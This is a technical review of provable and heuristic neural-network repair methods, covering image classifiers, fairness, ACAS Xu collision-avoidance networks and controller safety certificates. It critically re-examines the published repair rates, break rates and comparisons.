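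Suppose each module ignored the pixels and added 100 to the score of its own label. If N labels the clean picture 7, PatchPro switches on the modules for 7, and the repaired network then labels every attacked copy 7 too. The network would be robust around every picture that N labels correctly, with zero drawdown, even though the modules had learned nothing about digits. The training loss does not penalize such modules, because each one only has to give a single label the highest score.

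The results on larger networks were very similar. On CIFAR-10, PatchPro's DGSR was 93.4% for VGG19 and 88.3% for ResNet18, the same as the original networks' accuracy. These figures did not change when the developers doubled the radius or varied the number of modules from 50 to 1,000. On Tiny ImageNet, DGSR again equaled the original accuracy for both networks, at 64.4% and 68.2%.

The developers also tried a single module for all the neighborhoods, so the choice of module could no longer reveal the label. On CIFAR-10, RSR fell from 100% to between 8% and 18.2%, where random guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. They conclude that using many modules helps greatly. A simpler explanation is that most of the benefit comes from knowing which label to favor.

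A deployed classifier may receive only the attacked picture. N then mislabels it, and PatchPro switches on the modules for the wrong label, which could make the error worse. The developers suggest first detecting adversarial images and recovering their correct labels by sampling, but a system that could do this reliably would have little need for the patches.

The guarantee for the repaired neighborhoods on MNIST doesn't have this problem, because the indicator detects those neighborhoods from the attacked picture itself. However, a lookup table could do the same without any module. It would check whether a picture lies in an L∞ box, which takes one comparison per pixel, and return the stored label.

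PatchPro does not provide the guarantee for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Its modules for these datasets work on the features in the network's second-to-last layer. PatchPro attacks each image many times, draws a box around the resulting features, and trains the module on that box. Other images in the neighborhood can have features outside the box.

### What the other methods did for unseen images

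TRADES provides better evidence of generalization because it classifies an attacked picture without needing the clean one. The published tables have no row for the unrepaired network, but CARE's results give a rough idea of the starting point, because CARE fixed none of the listed images in the convolutional network. Its DGSR was about 71% at a radius of 0.05 and 8% at 0.1, and hardly varied with the number of images.

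With 1,000 repaired images, TRADES reached 92.1% and 67.8% at those two radii, with drawdown of 0.5 points or less. It made the network considerably more robust around images it had not trained on. At a radius of 0.3, however, its DGSR was zero.

This success did not extend to other networks. On the smaller fully connected network, TRADES reduced accuracy by 86.8 points in 14 of 15 settings, to about the level of guessing. On CIFAR-10 its DGSR never exceeded 6.7%, and on Tiny ImageNet accuracy fell by 43 to 65 points. The developers used its default settings, so some of these failures may be avoidable.

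Point repair with PRDNN seems to have made the convolutional network easier to attack. At a radius of 0.05, its DGSR was 37.5% after 50 repairs and 4.3% after 500, compared with roughly 71% for the network that CARE had barely repaired. Drawdown was 1 point or less in both cases, so a test on clean digits would have missed nearly all of this damage. The jumps that PRDNN creates between linear regions might make small changes to an input more dangerous, but APRNN, which doesn't create such jumps, had an even lower DGSR on the larger fully connected network, falling to 1.7% after 500 repairs.

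Some of the APRNN results are suspicious. In 10 of the 15 settings on the smaller fully connected network, its RSR was zero and its drawdown was between 48 and 84 points. A provable method should report failure in such cases, so this suggests numerical trouble or a mistake in the run. The results don't independently support ProRepair's comparison at 16 dimensions, because Jianan Ma and Jingyi Wang worked on both papers.

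### Repairing unfair treatment

A neighborhood can also contain people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender or race. *FairQuant Certifying and Quantifying Fairness of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) defines individual fairness as giving any two such people the same treatment. If a lending network approves a woman's application but rejects it when only the recorded gender changes, the repair set contains every version of the application that differs only in protected attributes, and the network must give them all the same answer.

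ProF, the method in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), comes from the team that developed ProRepair. It uses interval bound propagation to bound the network's output over the whole set of versions. For example, if an applicant's score is 0.3 + 0.4g and g can be anything from 0 to 1, the score lies between 0.3 and 0.7. With an approval threshold of 0.5, the decision could depend on g. Reducing the coefficient from 0.4 to 0.1 narrows the range to 0.3–0.4, so the network rejects every version. ProF combines such bounds with the allowed weight changes in a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. A solution guarantees equal treatment across the set around each repaired sample.

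ProF's best generalization results on four standard datasets were 95.93% on the full datasets and 93.16% on the entire input space. Generalization is easier to understand here than for adversarial images, because if gender affects the network's output in a similar way for many applicants, reducing that effect for a few of them should reduce it for the others too.

These figures don't show how much accuracy the repair loses, so they are hard to judge. A network that rejected everyone would be perfectly fair by this definition. So would a network whose first layer gave the protected attribute a weight of zero, since its output could not depend on that attribute. That repair takes no computation and generalizes to 100% of the input space, so ProF has to preserve more accuracy than it does to be worth using. ProF can also handle other definitions of fairness, for which removing one attribute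 may not be enough.

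## Experiments on aircraft collision-avoidance and control networks

The specification for a collision-avoidance network is a safety rule, for example that the network must advise a right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. Such a rule applies to every input in a region with only three or five dimensions, so researchers can sample the region densely and can sometimes prove that the network obeys the rule everywhere in it.

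Violations are usually rare in these networks, so drawdown matters more than it does for a classifier of foggy digit images. A repair that breaks a tiny share of the safe inputs can create more violations than it removes.

### Ten slices through one rule

In 2021 Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired violations of a single rule in the ACAS Xu network N₂,₉. They randomly picked ten two-dimensional slices of the input space that contained violations, and their method, PRDNN, repaired every point on all ten in 21 seconds. The minimal-modification method of Goldberger and colleagues had repaired only three points on the same network after running for a few days. PRDNN succeeded only by changing the last layer, and it proved that no repair existed for any other layer.

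Sotoudeh and Thakur then tested the repaired network on 5,466 violations from other slices and on 5,466 points that N had handled correctly. They compared PRDNN with ordinary fine-tuning of all layers and with the version that fine-tunes a single layer and stops early.

| Method | Unseen violations fixed | Correct points broken | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRDNN, last layer | 5,176 | 0 | 21 s |
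| Fine-tuning, all layers | 5,250 | 650 | 78 min, unfinished |
| Early-stopped fine-tuning, either of the last two layers | 5,466 | Under 55 | Under 3 s |
| Early-stopped fine-tuning, any other layer | Under 547 | Under 55 | Under 3 s |

(The paper gives 95.8% as the generalization of ordinary fine-tuning, but 5,250 out of 5,466 is 96.0%.)

Ordinary fine-tuning fixed slightly more violations than PRDNN but broke about 12% of the correct points. It also did worse than N on its own training points, a random sample of over 150,000 from the ten slices. N got 3 of these wrong, and the fine-tuned network got 181 wrong. That is still only about 0.1% of the sample, so most of the damage was evidently in places where fine-tuning had no examples.

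The early-stopped version did surprisingly well on the last two layers, where it fixed all the unseen violations while PRDNN left 290. Its errors on the two test sets add up to fewer than 55, which is lower than PRDNN's total. However, the repair was incomplete, leaving between 10 and 50 of the sampled repair points wrong, depending on the layer.

But adding up the two test sets is misleading, because they are the same size and violations are far rarer than correct points. Let v be the share of inputs at which N violates the rule, r the repair rate and b the break rate. The repaired network then violates the rule on a share

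v(1 − r) + (1 − v)b

of inputs. The repair reduces violations only if (1 − v)b is smaller than v·r. N got 3 of roughly 150,000 sampled points wrong, so v is about 0.002% on these slices. Even a repair that fixes every violation then has to break fewer than about one correct point in 50,000. This is a rough figure because it rests on three violations, but a break rate anywhere near 1% would clearly be far too high.

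PRDNN's result is the best of the four by this standard, but it doesn't show that the repair made the network safer overall. Finding no breaks among 5,466 points puts an upper limit of 0.055% on the break rate at best, which is about 27 times the break-even rate. PRDNN made the ten slices provably safe, but a test of this size can't establish whether violations became rarer elsewhere.

### Counting the new violations

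In 2023 Tao and colleagues tested APRNN on N₂,₉ with a much larger sample. They divided the input regions of five safety rules into five-dimensional boxes and repaired the network on 24 boxes that contained violations. They also required the network to give the same advisory throughout each box, which is stricter than the rules require. PRDNN can't repair networks on five-dimensional boxes, so they gave it 1,368 evenly spaced points from the same boxes.

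APRNN finished in 56 seconds and PRDNN in 848. PRDNN's network still had violations inside the boxes. Outside them, multiplying the published percentages by the sizes of the test sets gives these counts:

| | APRNN | PRDNN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations fixed, of 169,625 | 169,625 (100%) | 157,000 (92.58%) |
| Safe points broken, of 283,772,487 | 1,703,000 (0.60%) | 1,277,000 (0.45%) |
| Violations after the repair | 1,703,000 | 1,290,000 |

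On these points, the buggy network had 169,625 violations and about 1,700 safe points for every violation. APRNN's repaired network has about ten times as many violations, and PRDNN's has between seven and eight times as many. Tao and colleagues present 100% generalization and 0.60% drawdown as a good result, and the percentages look good side by side, but they don't account for how many more safe points there were than violations.

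Whether the aircraft would be less safe depends on how Tao and colleagues sampled the two sets of points, which they don't explain. If both sets came from one even grid, the counts are proportional to volume, and the repair raised the share of violating inputs from 0.06% to 0.60%. If they sampled the safe points more densely than the violations, the comparison overstates the harm. For APRNN's repair to leave the share of violating inputs unchanged, each violation in the test would have to represent about ten times as much of the input space as each safe point.

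The test set excludes violations inside the 24 repaired boxes. APRNN fixed all of these too, so it fixed more than 169,625 violations in total. If the drawdown set includes inputs to which none of the five rules applies, the break rate among the other inputs is higher than 0.60%, because an input can't violate a rule that doesn't apply to it.

The counts also weight all violations equally, even though a missed collision warning could kill people and an unnecessary instruction to turn is a nuisance. A breakdown by rule would show which kind the repairs introduced.

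The evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that both repairs did more harm than good outside the repaired boxes. Running N and N′ on the same random sample from the rules' input regions and counting each network's violations would settle the question.

PRDNN's break rate of 0.45% is also hard to reconcile with its 2021 result, when it repaired the last layer of the same network and broke none of the 5,466 correct points. A rate of 0.45% would have broken about 25. The 2021 repair covered one rule rather than five and did not require a constant advisory within each box, so it may have needed smaller changes to the weights. The 2021 test points also came from only a few slices, so they may have missed inputs that the repair broke.

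### A mirrored rule on a smaller network

HCAS is a simplified version of ACAS Xu with three inputs, small enough for researchers to list all the linear regions that a rule covers. In 2022 Fu and Li repaired an HCAS network to make it advise "strong right" whenever an intruder is near and approaching from the left. The original network violated this rule in 87 linear regions.

The test for side effects used the mirror image of the rule, which requires "strong left" when the intruder approaches from the right. The original network satisfied the mirrored rule in 79 linear regions. The table gives the share of these regions where each repair broke the mirrored rule, then the repaired network's accuracy on the training data. The original network's accuracy was 97.9%.

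| Faulty regions repaired | REASSURE | PRDNN, first hidden layer | PRDNN, last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0% / 98.1% | 4% / 89.6% | 16% / 71.4% |
| 20 | 0% / 98.1% | 8% / 83.1% | 66% / 70.5% |
| 50 | 0% / 98.1% | 8% / 83.8% | 66% / 70.5% |
| 87 | 0% / 97.8% | 0% / 85.6% | 66% / 70.5% |

Every method fixed all the regions it was given. But PRDNN's last-layer repair introduced errors in about 52 of the 79 regions that had been correct, so the aircraft would often get the wrong advice when an intruder came from the right.

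The last-layer results for 20, 50 and 87 regions are identical on every measure that Fu and Li report, so the linear program probably returned the same network each time. If it did, repairing 20 regions also fixed the other 67, which would be perfect generalization. Raising the score of "strong right" almost everywhere could produce both results. A network that always advised "strong right" would satisfy the repaired rule perfectly and violate the mirrored rule in all 79 regions. Generalization on a single safety rule is therefore weak evidence of a good repair unless the test also includes situations that call for a different advisory.

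REASSURE's 0% result is unsurprising, because its patches are local by design and the two rules cover separate parts of the input space. A harder test would have used correct regions right next to the faulty ones.

Accuracy was 98.1% after 50 repairs but fell to 97.8% after 87. Since the patches barely affect anything outside the faulty regions, the drop most likely comes from training examples inside the last 37 regions. If so, some of those examples are labeled with something other than "strong right" where the rule requires it. A repair can't satisfy the rule on those examples without lowering accuracy, so the drop would not be damage in the usual sense.

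In this experiment, repairing the last layer with PRDNN did far more damage than repairing the first hidden layer. In the ACAS Xu experiment, the last layer was the only one PRDNN could repair, and the repair broke none of the test points. As with image classifiers, no layer of a collision-avoidance network is reliably the safe choice.

### Repairing a whole rule

A repair proven to satisfy a rule across the rule's entire input region can't create new violations of that rule, so there are none to count. Tao and colleagues repaired N₂,₉ this way for all five of its rules in a second experiment.

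They cut the rules' input regions into 230 boxes and each box into 120 simplices, 27,600 in total. A simplex is the shape with the fewest corners in a given number of dimensions, such as a triangle in two. In five dimensions, a simplex has six corners and a box has 32, so simplices are easier for APRNN to handle. APRNN repaired the network in 102 seconds, and the repaired network provably obeys all five rules.

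Ma and colleagues (2025) tried to repair 36 ACAS Xu networks, N₂,₁ to N₅,₉, so that each would satisfy its safety property globally. ProRepair succeeded on all 36, but APRNN failed on 28, including N₂,₉.

| | Tao and colleagues, 2023 | Ma and colleagues, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Networks | N₂,₉ | 36, including N₂,₉ |
| Pieces given to APRNN | 27,600 simplices | More than 500 subspaces |
| Time for a successful APRNN repair | 102 s | 20 to 26 s |
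| APRNN on N₂,₉ | Repaired | Failed |

Both results can be true, because a failure of APRNN rules out only repairs that use the chosen pieces, layers and on/off patterns. If Ma and colleagues used only slightly more than 500 pieces, each piece was probably much larger than Tao and colleagues' simplices, and a single pattern is harder to impose on a large piece. The shorter running times also suggest smaller linear programs.

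The choice of layers may also matter. Tao and colleagues used different layer settings for their two experiments on N₂,₉, which suggests that they adjusted the settings to the task. Ma and colleagues may have used one configuration for every network, since their eight successful repairs with APRNN all took about the same time. APRNN may therefore have repaired only eight of the 36 networks because it is hard to set up, rather than because it can't repair the others. Running it on all 36 networks with the 2023 partition would show which explanation is right.

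APRNN is still at a disadvantage because its user has to divide the input space by hand before the repair, whereas ProRepair splits it automatically where the proof fails. ProRepair needed between 22 and 445 pieces and took at most 21 seconds. For N₂,₉ it used 424 pieces and took 7.8 seconds.

ProRepair seems to depend on a complete verifier, which always reaches a definite answer given enough time. Because ProRepair's usual verifier can't always confirm a correct repair, Ma and colleagues also called a complete one when the number of pieces reached 100 and again each time it doubled. Of the 36 repairs, 24 ended with 101 to 142 pieces, five with 202 to 268, and three with 413 to 445. Nearly all therefore stopped soon after a call to the complete verifier, which probably supplied the final proof. This works for networks with about 13,000 parameters, but complete verification becomes too slow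 for large image classifiers.

Ma and colleagues do not report drawdown for these repairs because the training and test data for ACAS Xu are not public. The omission matters because ProRepair's proof covers only the rules, and a rule usually permits many different behaviors. For example, the rule used in Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair accepts either of two advisories, so a network that gave one of them for every input would satisfy it.

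Nobody has shown that the 36 repaired networks still give sensible advice. Other verifier-guided training has sometimes severely damaged a network's behavior outside the specification, as ART did to a digit classifier in PatchPro's comparison. But ProRepair caused little drawdown on images, so there is no particular reason to expect such damage in these networks.

The grid comparison that Boetius and colleagues used would measure this for ProRepair and for APRNN's whole-rule repair without the original data. Comparing each repaired network with the original would show how often the advisory changed on inputs where the original had broken no rule. Some changes might be improvements, but a network that changed its advice on 20% of such inputs would need much more testing before anyone flew with it.

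### Repairing a safety certificate

A rule about single outputs doesn't guarantee that a moving system stays safe, because each action affects where the system goes next. A barrier certificate deals with this by assigning a number B(x) to every state x of the system. It must meet three conditions:

- B is zero or negative at every starting state.
- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- At each step, the new value of B is at most λ times the old one, for some λ between 0 and 1.

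If B starts at zero or below, the third condition keeps it there, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. The certificate can be a neural network too. Because it doesn't control the system, repairing only the certificate leaves the system's behavior unchanged, so drawdown in the usual sense is zero.

*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* considers what to do when a new obstacle appears after the controller is in use. The old certificate may have a negative value at the obstacle, and the controller may steer straight into it. The method draws a box around the obstacle and keeps the old controller and certificate everywhere else. Inside the box, it tries three stages in turn:

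1. It keeps the controller fixed and uses a linear program to find new last-layer weights for the certificate.
2. It adjusts the controller together with those weights.
3. It retrains both the controller and the certificate, but only for the box.

A final check compares the two certificates wherever the system can enter or leave the box. Without it, B could jump from negative to positive at the edge, and the overall proof would fail.

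The experiments used four simulated control problems: the nonlinear systems B1 and B2, Pendulum, and Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. Five obstacles appeared one after another in each problem. The method restored a proof of safety in all 20 cases. The first stage was enough in 15 of them, three needed the second stage, and two needed the third.

An earlier repair often made later ones easier. In Mountain Car and Pendulum, the first two stages failed for all five obstacles when they started from the original certificate. Once the third stage had produced a certificate for the first obstacle, the first stage could adapt it to each of the other four in under 15 seconds. This is a kind of generalization, but each new obstacle still needed its own linear program and proof.

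### How large the repaired region should be

A smaller box gives better locality because it limits the repair to a smaller part of the controller, but a box that is too small may leave no room to steer around the obstacle. The experiments varied the width of the box around the third obstacle in each problem. The first column gives the box's width as a multiple of the obstacle's width, and the other columns give the repair time and the stage that succeeded.

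| Box width | B1 | B2 | Mountain Car | Pendulum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.4 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| 4.2 | Failed | Failed | 8.2 s (first) | 10.5 s (first) |
| 5.0 | 11.0 s (first) | 8.9 s (first) | 11.9 s (first) | 14.5 s (first) |
| 5.8 | 17.2 s (first) | 12.5 s (first) | 95.0 s (second) | 159.8 s (second) |
| 6.6 | 92.4 s (second) | 95.4 s (second) | 402.5 s (third) | 862.6 s (third) |

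(The times for the third stage leave out the earlier stages that failed.)

The usable range of box sizes is narrow. A box 3.4 times as wide as the obstacle was too small for every problem, and one 6.6 times as wide always required changes to the controller. A larger box has more grid points to check, and the first stage succeeds only if the old controller is safe over more of the space.

The paper recommends "doubling the obstacle size" as a starting point, which is easy to misread. The default box in the experiments extends past the obstacle by twice the obstacle's width on each side, so it is five times as wide as the obstacle. A box only twice as wide would be smaller than any that worked. Even the default is only a reasonable first guess, because the test used just one obstacle per problem.

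### Local repair against retraining and shielding

The main baseline retrained the controller and the certificate for the whole state space. It succeeded in only three of the 20 cases within the two-hour limit, each time for the first obstacle.

| Problem | Global retraining | Localized repair | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | 22 times |
| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | 26 times |
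| Mountain Car | 1,114 s | 322 s | 3.5 times |

The published average speed-up of 17.3 is the mean of these three figures. It excludes the 17 cases in which retraining timed out, where the advantage was probably larger. The speed-up for Mountain Car is much smaller because the repair needed all three stages.

Global retraining is a weak baseline because it started from scratch each time, while someone who already had a working controller would more likely start from its weights. The experiments did not include retraining from the existing controller and certificate. Retraining at two higher learning rates failed in every case, so a poor choice of learning rate is not an obvious explanation for the timeouts.

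After five obstacles, the locally repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward on average than the original controller. This is the closest result to drawdown in these experiments, but some of the loss may be unavoidable, because any safe controller has to take a worse route if an obstacle blocks the best one. Comparing the repaired controller with the best safe controller for the new layout would show how much of the loss comes from the repair. Global retraining lost more reward, mainly because it often timed out without producing a safe controller, and the resulting collisions were penalized.

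Another alternative is shielding, which leaves the controller unchanged and overrides unsafe actions while the system runs. Over 200 runs with three obstacles in B1, shielding took 573 seconds of computation and succeeded 97% of the time. Localized repair took 96 seconds and succeeded every time.

Whether repair or shielding takes less computation depends on how long the obstacle stays. A shield adds computation to every run, while a repair is computed only once. Dividing the repair time for the first obstacle by the shield's average time per run shows that repair takes less total time after about 50 runs in B1 and about 133 in Pendulum. Repair is clearly the better choice for a rock that blocks a mine tunnel for months. For a person who walks past once, the shield takes less computation, and the first repair in Pendulum would take more than 15 minutes, so the person would be gone before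 it finished.

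## Broad comparisons and an industrial case report

Developers of one of the competing methods have run nearly all the comparisons so far. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025), presented at the software engineering conference ICSE 2026, instead tests sixteen existing methods under a single protocol. It is more independent than most, though one of its authors, Jianjun Zhao, also worked on two of the sixteen methods, FSGMix and DeepRepair.

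### Sixteen methods under one protocol

The study covers ordinary misclassifications by five image classifiers. The smallest is an eight-layer digit network, and the largest is DenseNet121, a 249-layer ImageNet classifier. The other three classify faces (UTKFace), CIFAR-10 photographs, and CIFAR-10S, a version of CIFAR-10 that mixes color and grayscale photographs. The study does not cover backdoors or safety rules.

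A study by You and colleagues used separate images for repairing a network, choosing its best version and running the final test, and it ran every method three times. It grouped the methods by what they change. Model-level methods retrain or fine-tune the whole network, layer-level methods change particular layers, and neuron-level methods change the weights of a few suspicious neurons.

The comparison by You and colleagues includes few provable repair methods. The two layer-level methods are REASSURE and the multi-layer minimal modification of Refaeli and Katz, and one neuron-level method, VeRe, uses a verifier's approximations to decide which neurons to change. Of the 36 candidates, You and colleagues dropped 19 that they could not reproduce or adapt, including PRDNN and APRNN. ProRepair was not a candidate.

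Besides accuracy, the study measures the share of wrong test images that a repair fixes and the negative flip rate, which is the share of all test images that go from right to wrong. (The printed formula for the repair rate divides by all test images, but the results fit the accuracies only if the divisor is the number of wrong ones.) Multiplying the rates by the size of each test set gives counts:

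| Method | Test set | Wrong before | Fixed | Broken | Accuracy change, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apricot (model) | MNIST | 105 | 78 | 20 | +1.2 |
| Apricot (model) | CIFAR-10 | 689 | 254 | 269 | −0.3 |
| HUDD (model) | CIFAR-10 | 689 | 251 | 239 | +0.3 |
| HUDD (model) | CIFAR-10S | 3,446 | 987 | 659 | +3.3 |
| FSGMix (model) | ImageNet | 7,075 | 917 | 878 | +0.2 |
| I-REPAIR (neuron) | CIFAR-10 | 689 | 135 | 368 | −4.7 |
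| GenMuNN (neuron) | CIFAR-10 | 689 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Apricot trains about 20 extra networks on parts of the training data and moves the original network's weights toward those of the extra networks that get the failing images right. HUDD groups the failures by their internal heatmaps and retrains on images that resemble each group. FSGMix fine-tunes on training images altered to resemble the failures.

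Several of these repairs barely changed accuracy but replaced hundreds of old errors with new ones. FSGMix, for example, raised ImageNet accuracy by only 0.2 points while introducing errors on almost as many photographs as it corrected.

You et al. count only 11 of 63 combinations of method and dataset in which a repair fixed more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy, and 10 of those 11 used model-level methods. The published results seem to contain 12 such combinations, seven of them on MNIST. On average, model-level methods fixed 14.8% of errors, neuron-level methods 7.3% and layer-level methods 6.0%. Model-level methods also had the highest rate of negative flips, at 1.9%, compared with 1.7% for neuron-level methods and 0.9% for layer-level methods.

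The study also ranks model-level methods first for accuracy, with an average relative gain of 0.17%, compared with losses of 0.50% for layer-level and 1.01% for neuron-level methods. But the model-level average excludes five of the 30 cases, in which the repair lowered accuracy by more than 10%. You and colleagues marked these cases as "corrupted" and gave no figures for them. Three of the five came from the editable training of Sinitsin and colleagues. Including all five would turn the average gain into a loss of at least 1.3%, worse than the neuron-level average. Excluding them is reasonable for a user who would notice a ruined network and discard it, but it hides how often these methods fail.

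### Robustness, fairness and the missing all-rounder

To test robustness, You et al. attacked each repaired network with small computed changes to the images. Apricot cut the attack's success rate on MNIST by about 70%, to 23%. HUDD did well on accuracy but made all five networks easier to attack, though the effect on ImageNet was negligible.

They measured fairness by the difference in true and false positive rates between two groups, such as racial groups in the face dataset. Refaeli and Katz's repair did worst, widening the gap on faces by 44%, from 0.020 to 0.029, though part of that increase could be chance in a test with 1,976 faces. INNER, a neuron-level method that aligns the internal features of failing images with those of normal ones, narrowed the gap on CIFAR-10S by 8% but lowered accuracy by five points.

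No method was in the top statistical group on every measure. Apricot came closest. It was in the top group for repair rate, robustness and fairness, and tied for the top place in accuracy. But it ranked near the bottom for negative flips, took 227 hours on CIFAR-10 and ruined the ImageNet classifier.

REASSURE ran on only two of the five networks because it needs three consecutive fully connected layers. On MNIST it fixed about seven of the 105 misclassified test digits and broke about seven that had been right. On CIFAR-10 it fixed about 29 of 689 errors. That is little generalization, but REASSURE's pixel-level patches showed none in earlier digit experiments. If the patches here were in the late layers, that would explain the difference and give some support to Fu and Li's suggestion that feature-space patches generalize better.

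The CIFAR-10 figures for REASSURE are inconsistent, however. Accuracy fell by 0.46 percentage points, but the negative flip rate, which is the share of images that the repair broke, is only 0.12%. Accuracy can't fall by more than that rate. You et al. recommend REASSURE for cases where avoiding new errors matters most, so this discrepancy needs an explanation.

The other guaranteed method did no better. To save time, You et al. let it change only one part of each network. It fixed no test images on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and on faces it fixed about 33 and broke about 64.

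You and colleagues also tried running N and N′ together and combining their answers, for instance by averaging their confidence in each label. In the example they analyze, Apricot applied to faces, this reduced the number of negative flips and the damage to fairness and robustness. Running both networks takes twice the computation. If N′ came from a provable repair method, combining the answers would also void the guarantee, because the average of a wrong answer and a right one can still be wrong.

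This kind of study is the best available guide to which method to try first. It is a weaker guide to how a deployed system will behave, because the test images come from the same collections as the training images and every newly misclassified image counts the same, however serious the mistake would be.

### Searching over a few weights

Several of the neuron-level methods descend from Arachne, which Sohn and colleagues introduced in 2019. Arachne selects last-layer weights that contribute strongly to the wrong output and have a large loss gradient. It then searches for new values for those weights using particle swarm optimization, which repeatedly moves many candidate settings toward the best ones found so far. Arachne reduced the most frequent type of error in a CIFAR-10 classifier by 27.5%.

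NeuRecover, which Tokui and colleagues presented in 2022, adds information from the training history. It compares the final network with the network one training round earlier. It selects weights that changed a lot and that matter for images which went from right to wrong, and it leaves out weights that matter for images which improved. In one experiment the target was cats that a VGG16 network labeled as dogs. The rates on held-out CIFAR-10 images correspond to roughly these counts:

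| Method | Target-label errors fixed, of 339 | Images broken, any label | Accuracy change, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeuRecover | 16 | 40 | +0.33 |
| Arachne | 113 | 301 | −1.00 |
| Retraining | 59 | 400 | +1.23 |

NeuRecover broke far fewer images than the others but fixed few of the errors it targeted. The repaired network still classified 33 more images correctly overall, so NeuRecover must have fixed about 57 errors on labels it did not target. Tokui and colleagues had to write their own version of Arachne because its code was not public, so the original might have done better.

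They also discussed targeted repair at an informal workshop with practitioners from more than ten companies. The participants all agreed that it mattered and gave examples, such as a classifier mistaking a stop sign for something else. For such a system, fixing 113 errors could justify introducing 301 new ones if the new ones were harmless, but repair and break rates don't measure how harmful the errors are.

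### RepTran and the arithmetic of rare errors

*REPTRAN* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) brought this approach to vision transformers. Each block of a transformer contains a small feed-forward network with one hidden layer, and RepTran changes only the network in the last block. It gives priority to hidden neurons that are strongly active on the failing images and whose variability differs between images the model gets right and images it gets wrong. It combines this with Arachne's two criteria to pick 472 of the roughly 4.7 million weights. It then searches for new values by differential evolution, which repeatedly mixes candidate settings and keeps the better ones.

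The test used 18 narrow types of error on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, such as one class mistaken for another. On images held out from the repair, RepTran fixed 74.7% of the targeted errors on average and caused new errors on 1.5% of the images that had been classified correctly. Arachne fixed 17.1% and caused new errors on 0.2%.

Ishimoto and colleagues call the trade-off reasonable, but the test set had only 8 to 42 examples of each type of error, compared with about 9,000 correctly classified images. An average RepTran repair fixed about 15 targeted errors and broke about 134 correctly classified images, while Arachne fixed about three and broke roughly 13. RepTran broke more images than it repaired for all 18 types of error, by about four to one in the best cases and about 40 to one in the worst.

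Overall accuracy may have fallen by less than these counts suggest, because a repair can also fix errors it wasn't aimed at, as NeuRecover did. Ishimoto and colleagues do not report accuracy after repair, so the net effect is unknown.

Their combined score is the harmonic mean of the repair rate and one minus the break rate, and it changes little when the break rate rises. With a repair rate of 90%, raising the break rate from 1% to 5% lowers the score only from 0.94 to 0.92, but on 9,000 images that the original network classified correctly, it raises the number of new errors from 90 to 450.

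Much of RepTran's lead over Arachne comes from changing more weights. Arachne selected only 11 on average, and when Ishimoto and colleagues modified it to select as many weights as RepTran, RepTran had a significantly higher repair rate in only one of eight comparisons.

They also tested PRoViT, which makes this one of the few evaluations of provable repair by a team that didn't develop the method. They applied it to the feed-forward network that RepTran changes instead of the classifier's last layer. In relative terms, the version that fine-tunes briefly and then solves a linear program fixed 5% more than RepTran and broke 20% less, but took 51% longer. The version without fine-tuning ran out of time on five of the nine Tiny ImageNet tasks. Nawas and colleagues designed PRoViT for a part of the network where the linear program stays small, so these running times don't apply to the original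 method.

Ishimoto and colleagues also counted the images that each method broke in all five runs and that neither of the other two methods broke every time. PRoViT had 525 of these, RepTran 137 and the modified Arachne 81. PRoViT probably had the most, despite its lower break rate, because it gives nearly the same network every time and so breaks mostly the same images. A random search tends to break different images in each run, and the count excludes images that a method broke in only some runs.

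### SHARPEN

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SHARPEN, which chooses the weights differently. It estimates each neuron's contribution to the output by approximating its Shapley value, a concept from game theory that divides a result among the members of a team according to the difference each one makes. SHARPEN selects the neurons whose contributions differ most between the faulty network and a clean one. A search called CMA-ES then draws random weight changes from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts the distribution toward the changes that worked best.

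The localization matters. When Sun and colleagues changed random neurons instead of the selected ones, a backdoor's success rate fell by 0.5% rather than 99.1%. But the clean network in their backdoor example is the attacked network as it was before the attack. A victim would not usually have that network, and anyone who did could go back to using it.

Sun and colleagues report relative changes in attack success and clean accuracy instead of repair and break rates. These are averages over three backdoor attacks, in percent:

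| Network and data | SHARPEN: attack / accuracy | APRNN: attack / accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | −98.7 / −1.0 | −96.9 / −3.8 |
| ResNet18, traffic signs | −100.0 / +4.7 | −99.5 / −21.7 |
| VGG16, ten ImageNet classes | −91.9 / −5.3 | −83.6 / −0.5 |

APRNN did much better on VGG networks here than in the backdoor experiments of Ma and colleagues, where it lowered their accuracy by at least 39 points whenever it found a repair. One possible reason is that Ma and colleagues required the true label for every poisoned image. That is a stricter goal than reducing attack success, which falls whenever an image no longer gets the attacker's label, even if the new label is also wrong. The datasets and repair sets also differed.

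SHARPEN's main reported lead in backdoor removal, 10.56 points over INNER on a combined score, is based partly on an impossible figure. INNER reportedly raised a ResNet18 network's accuracy by 19.86% from 86.89%, which would put it above 100%.

On adversarial images, SHARPEN reduced attack success by 95.0% for one network and 99.8% for another, with less than 1% loss of accuracy. The test images seem to have been attacks on the unrepaired network, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the repaired network would resist new attacks computed against it.

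### Car images at Fujitsu

Engineers at Fujitsu had the stricter goal of repairing a network without breaking anything, because their customers expect this of ordinary software. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* describes their attempt on a network that sorts car images into seven classes. The company had collected the 10,186 images with security applications in mind. The engineers used a simplified version of NeuRecover that needs no training history, because nobody had recorded one.

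They worked on three cases: partly hidden cars, front and rear views, and front and rear views that were rare in training but common later. They searched by hand, trying 66 combinations of settings and running each ten times. They report finding settings that repaired failures without regressions, but they don't report how many of the 660 runs achieved this.

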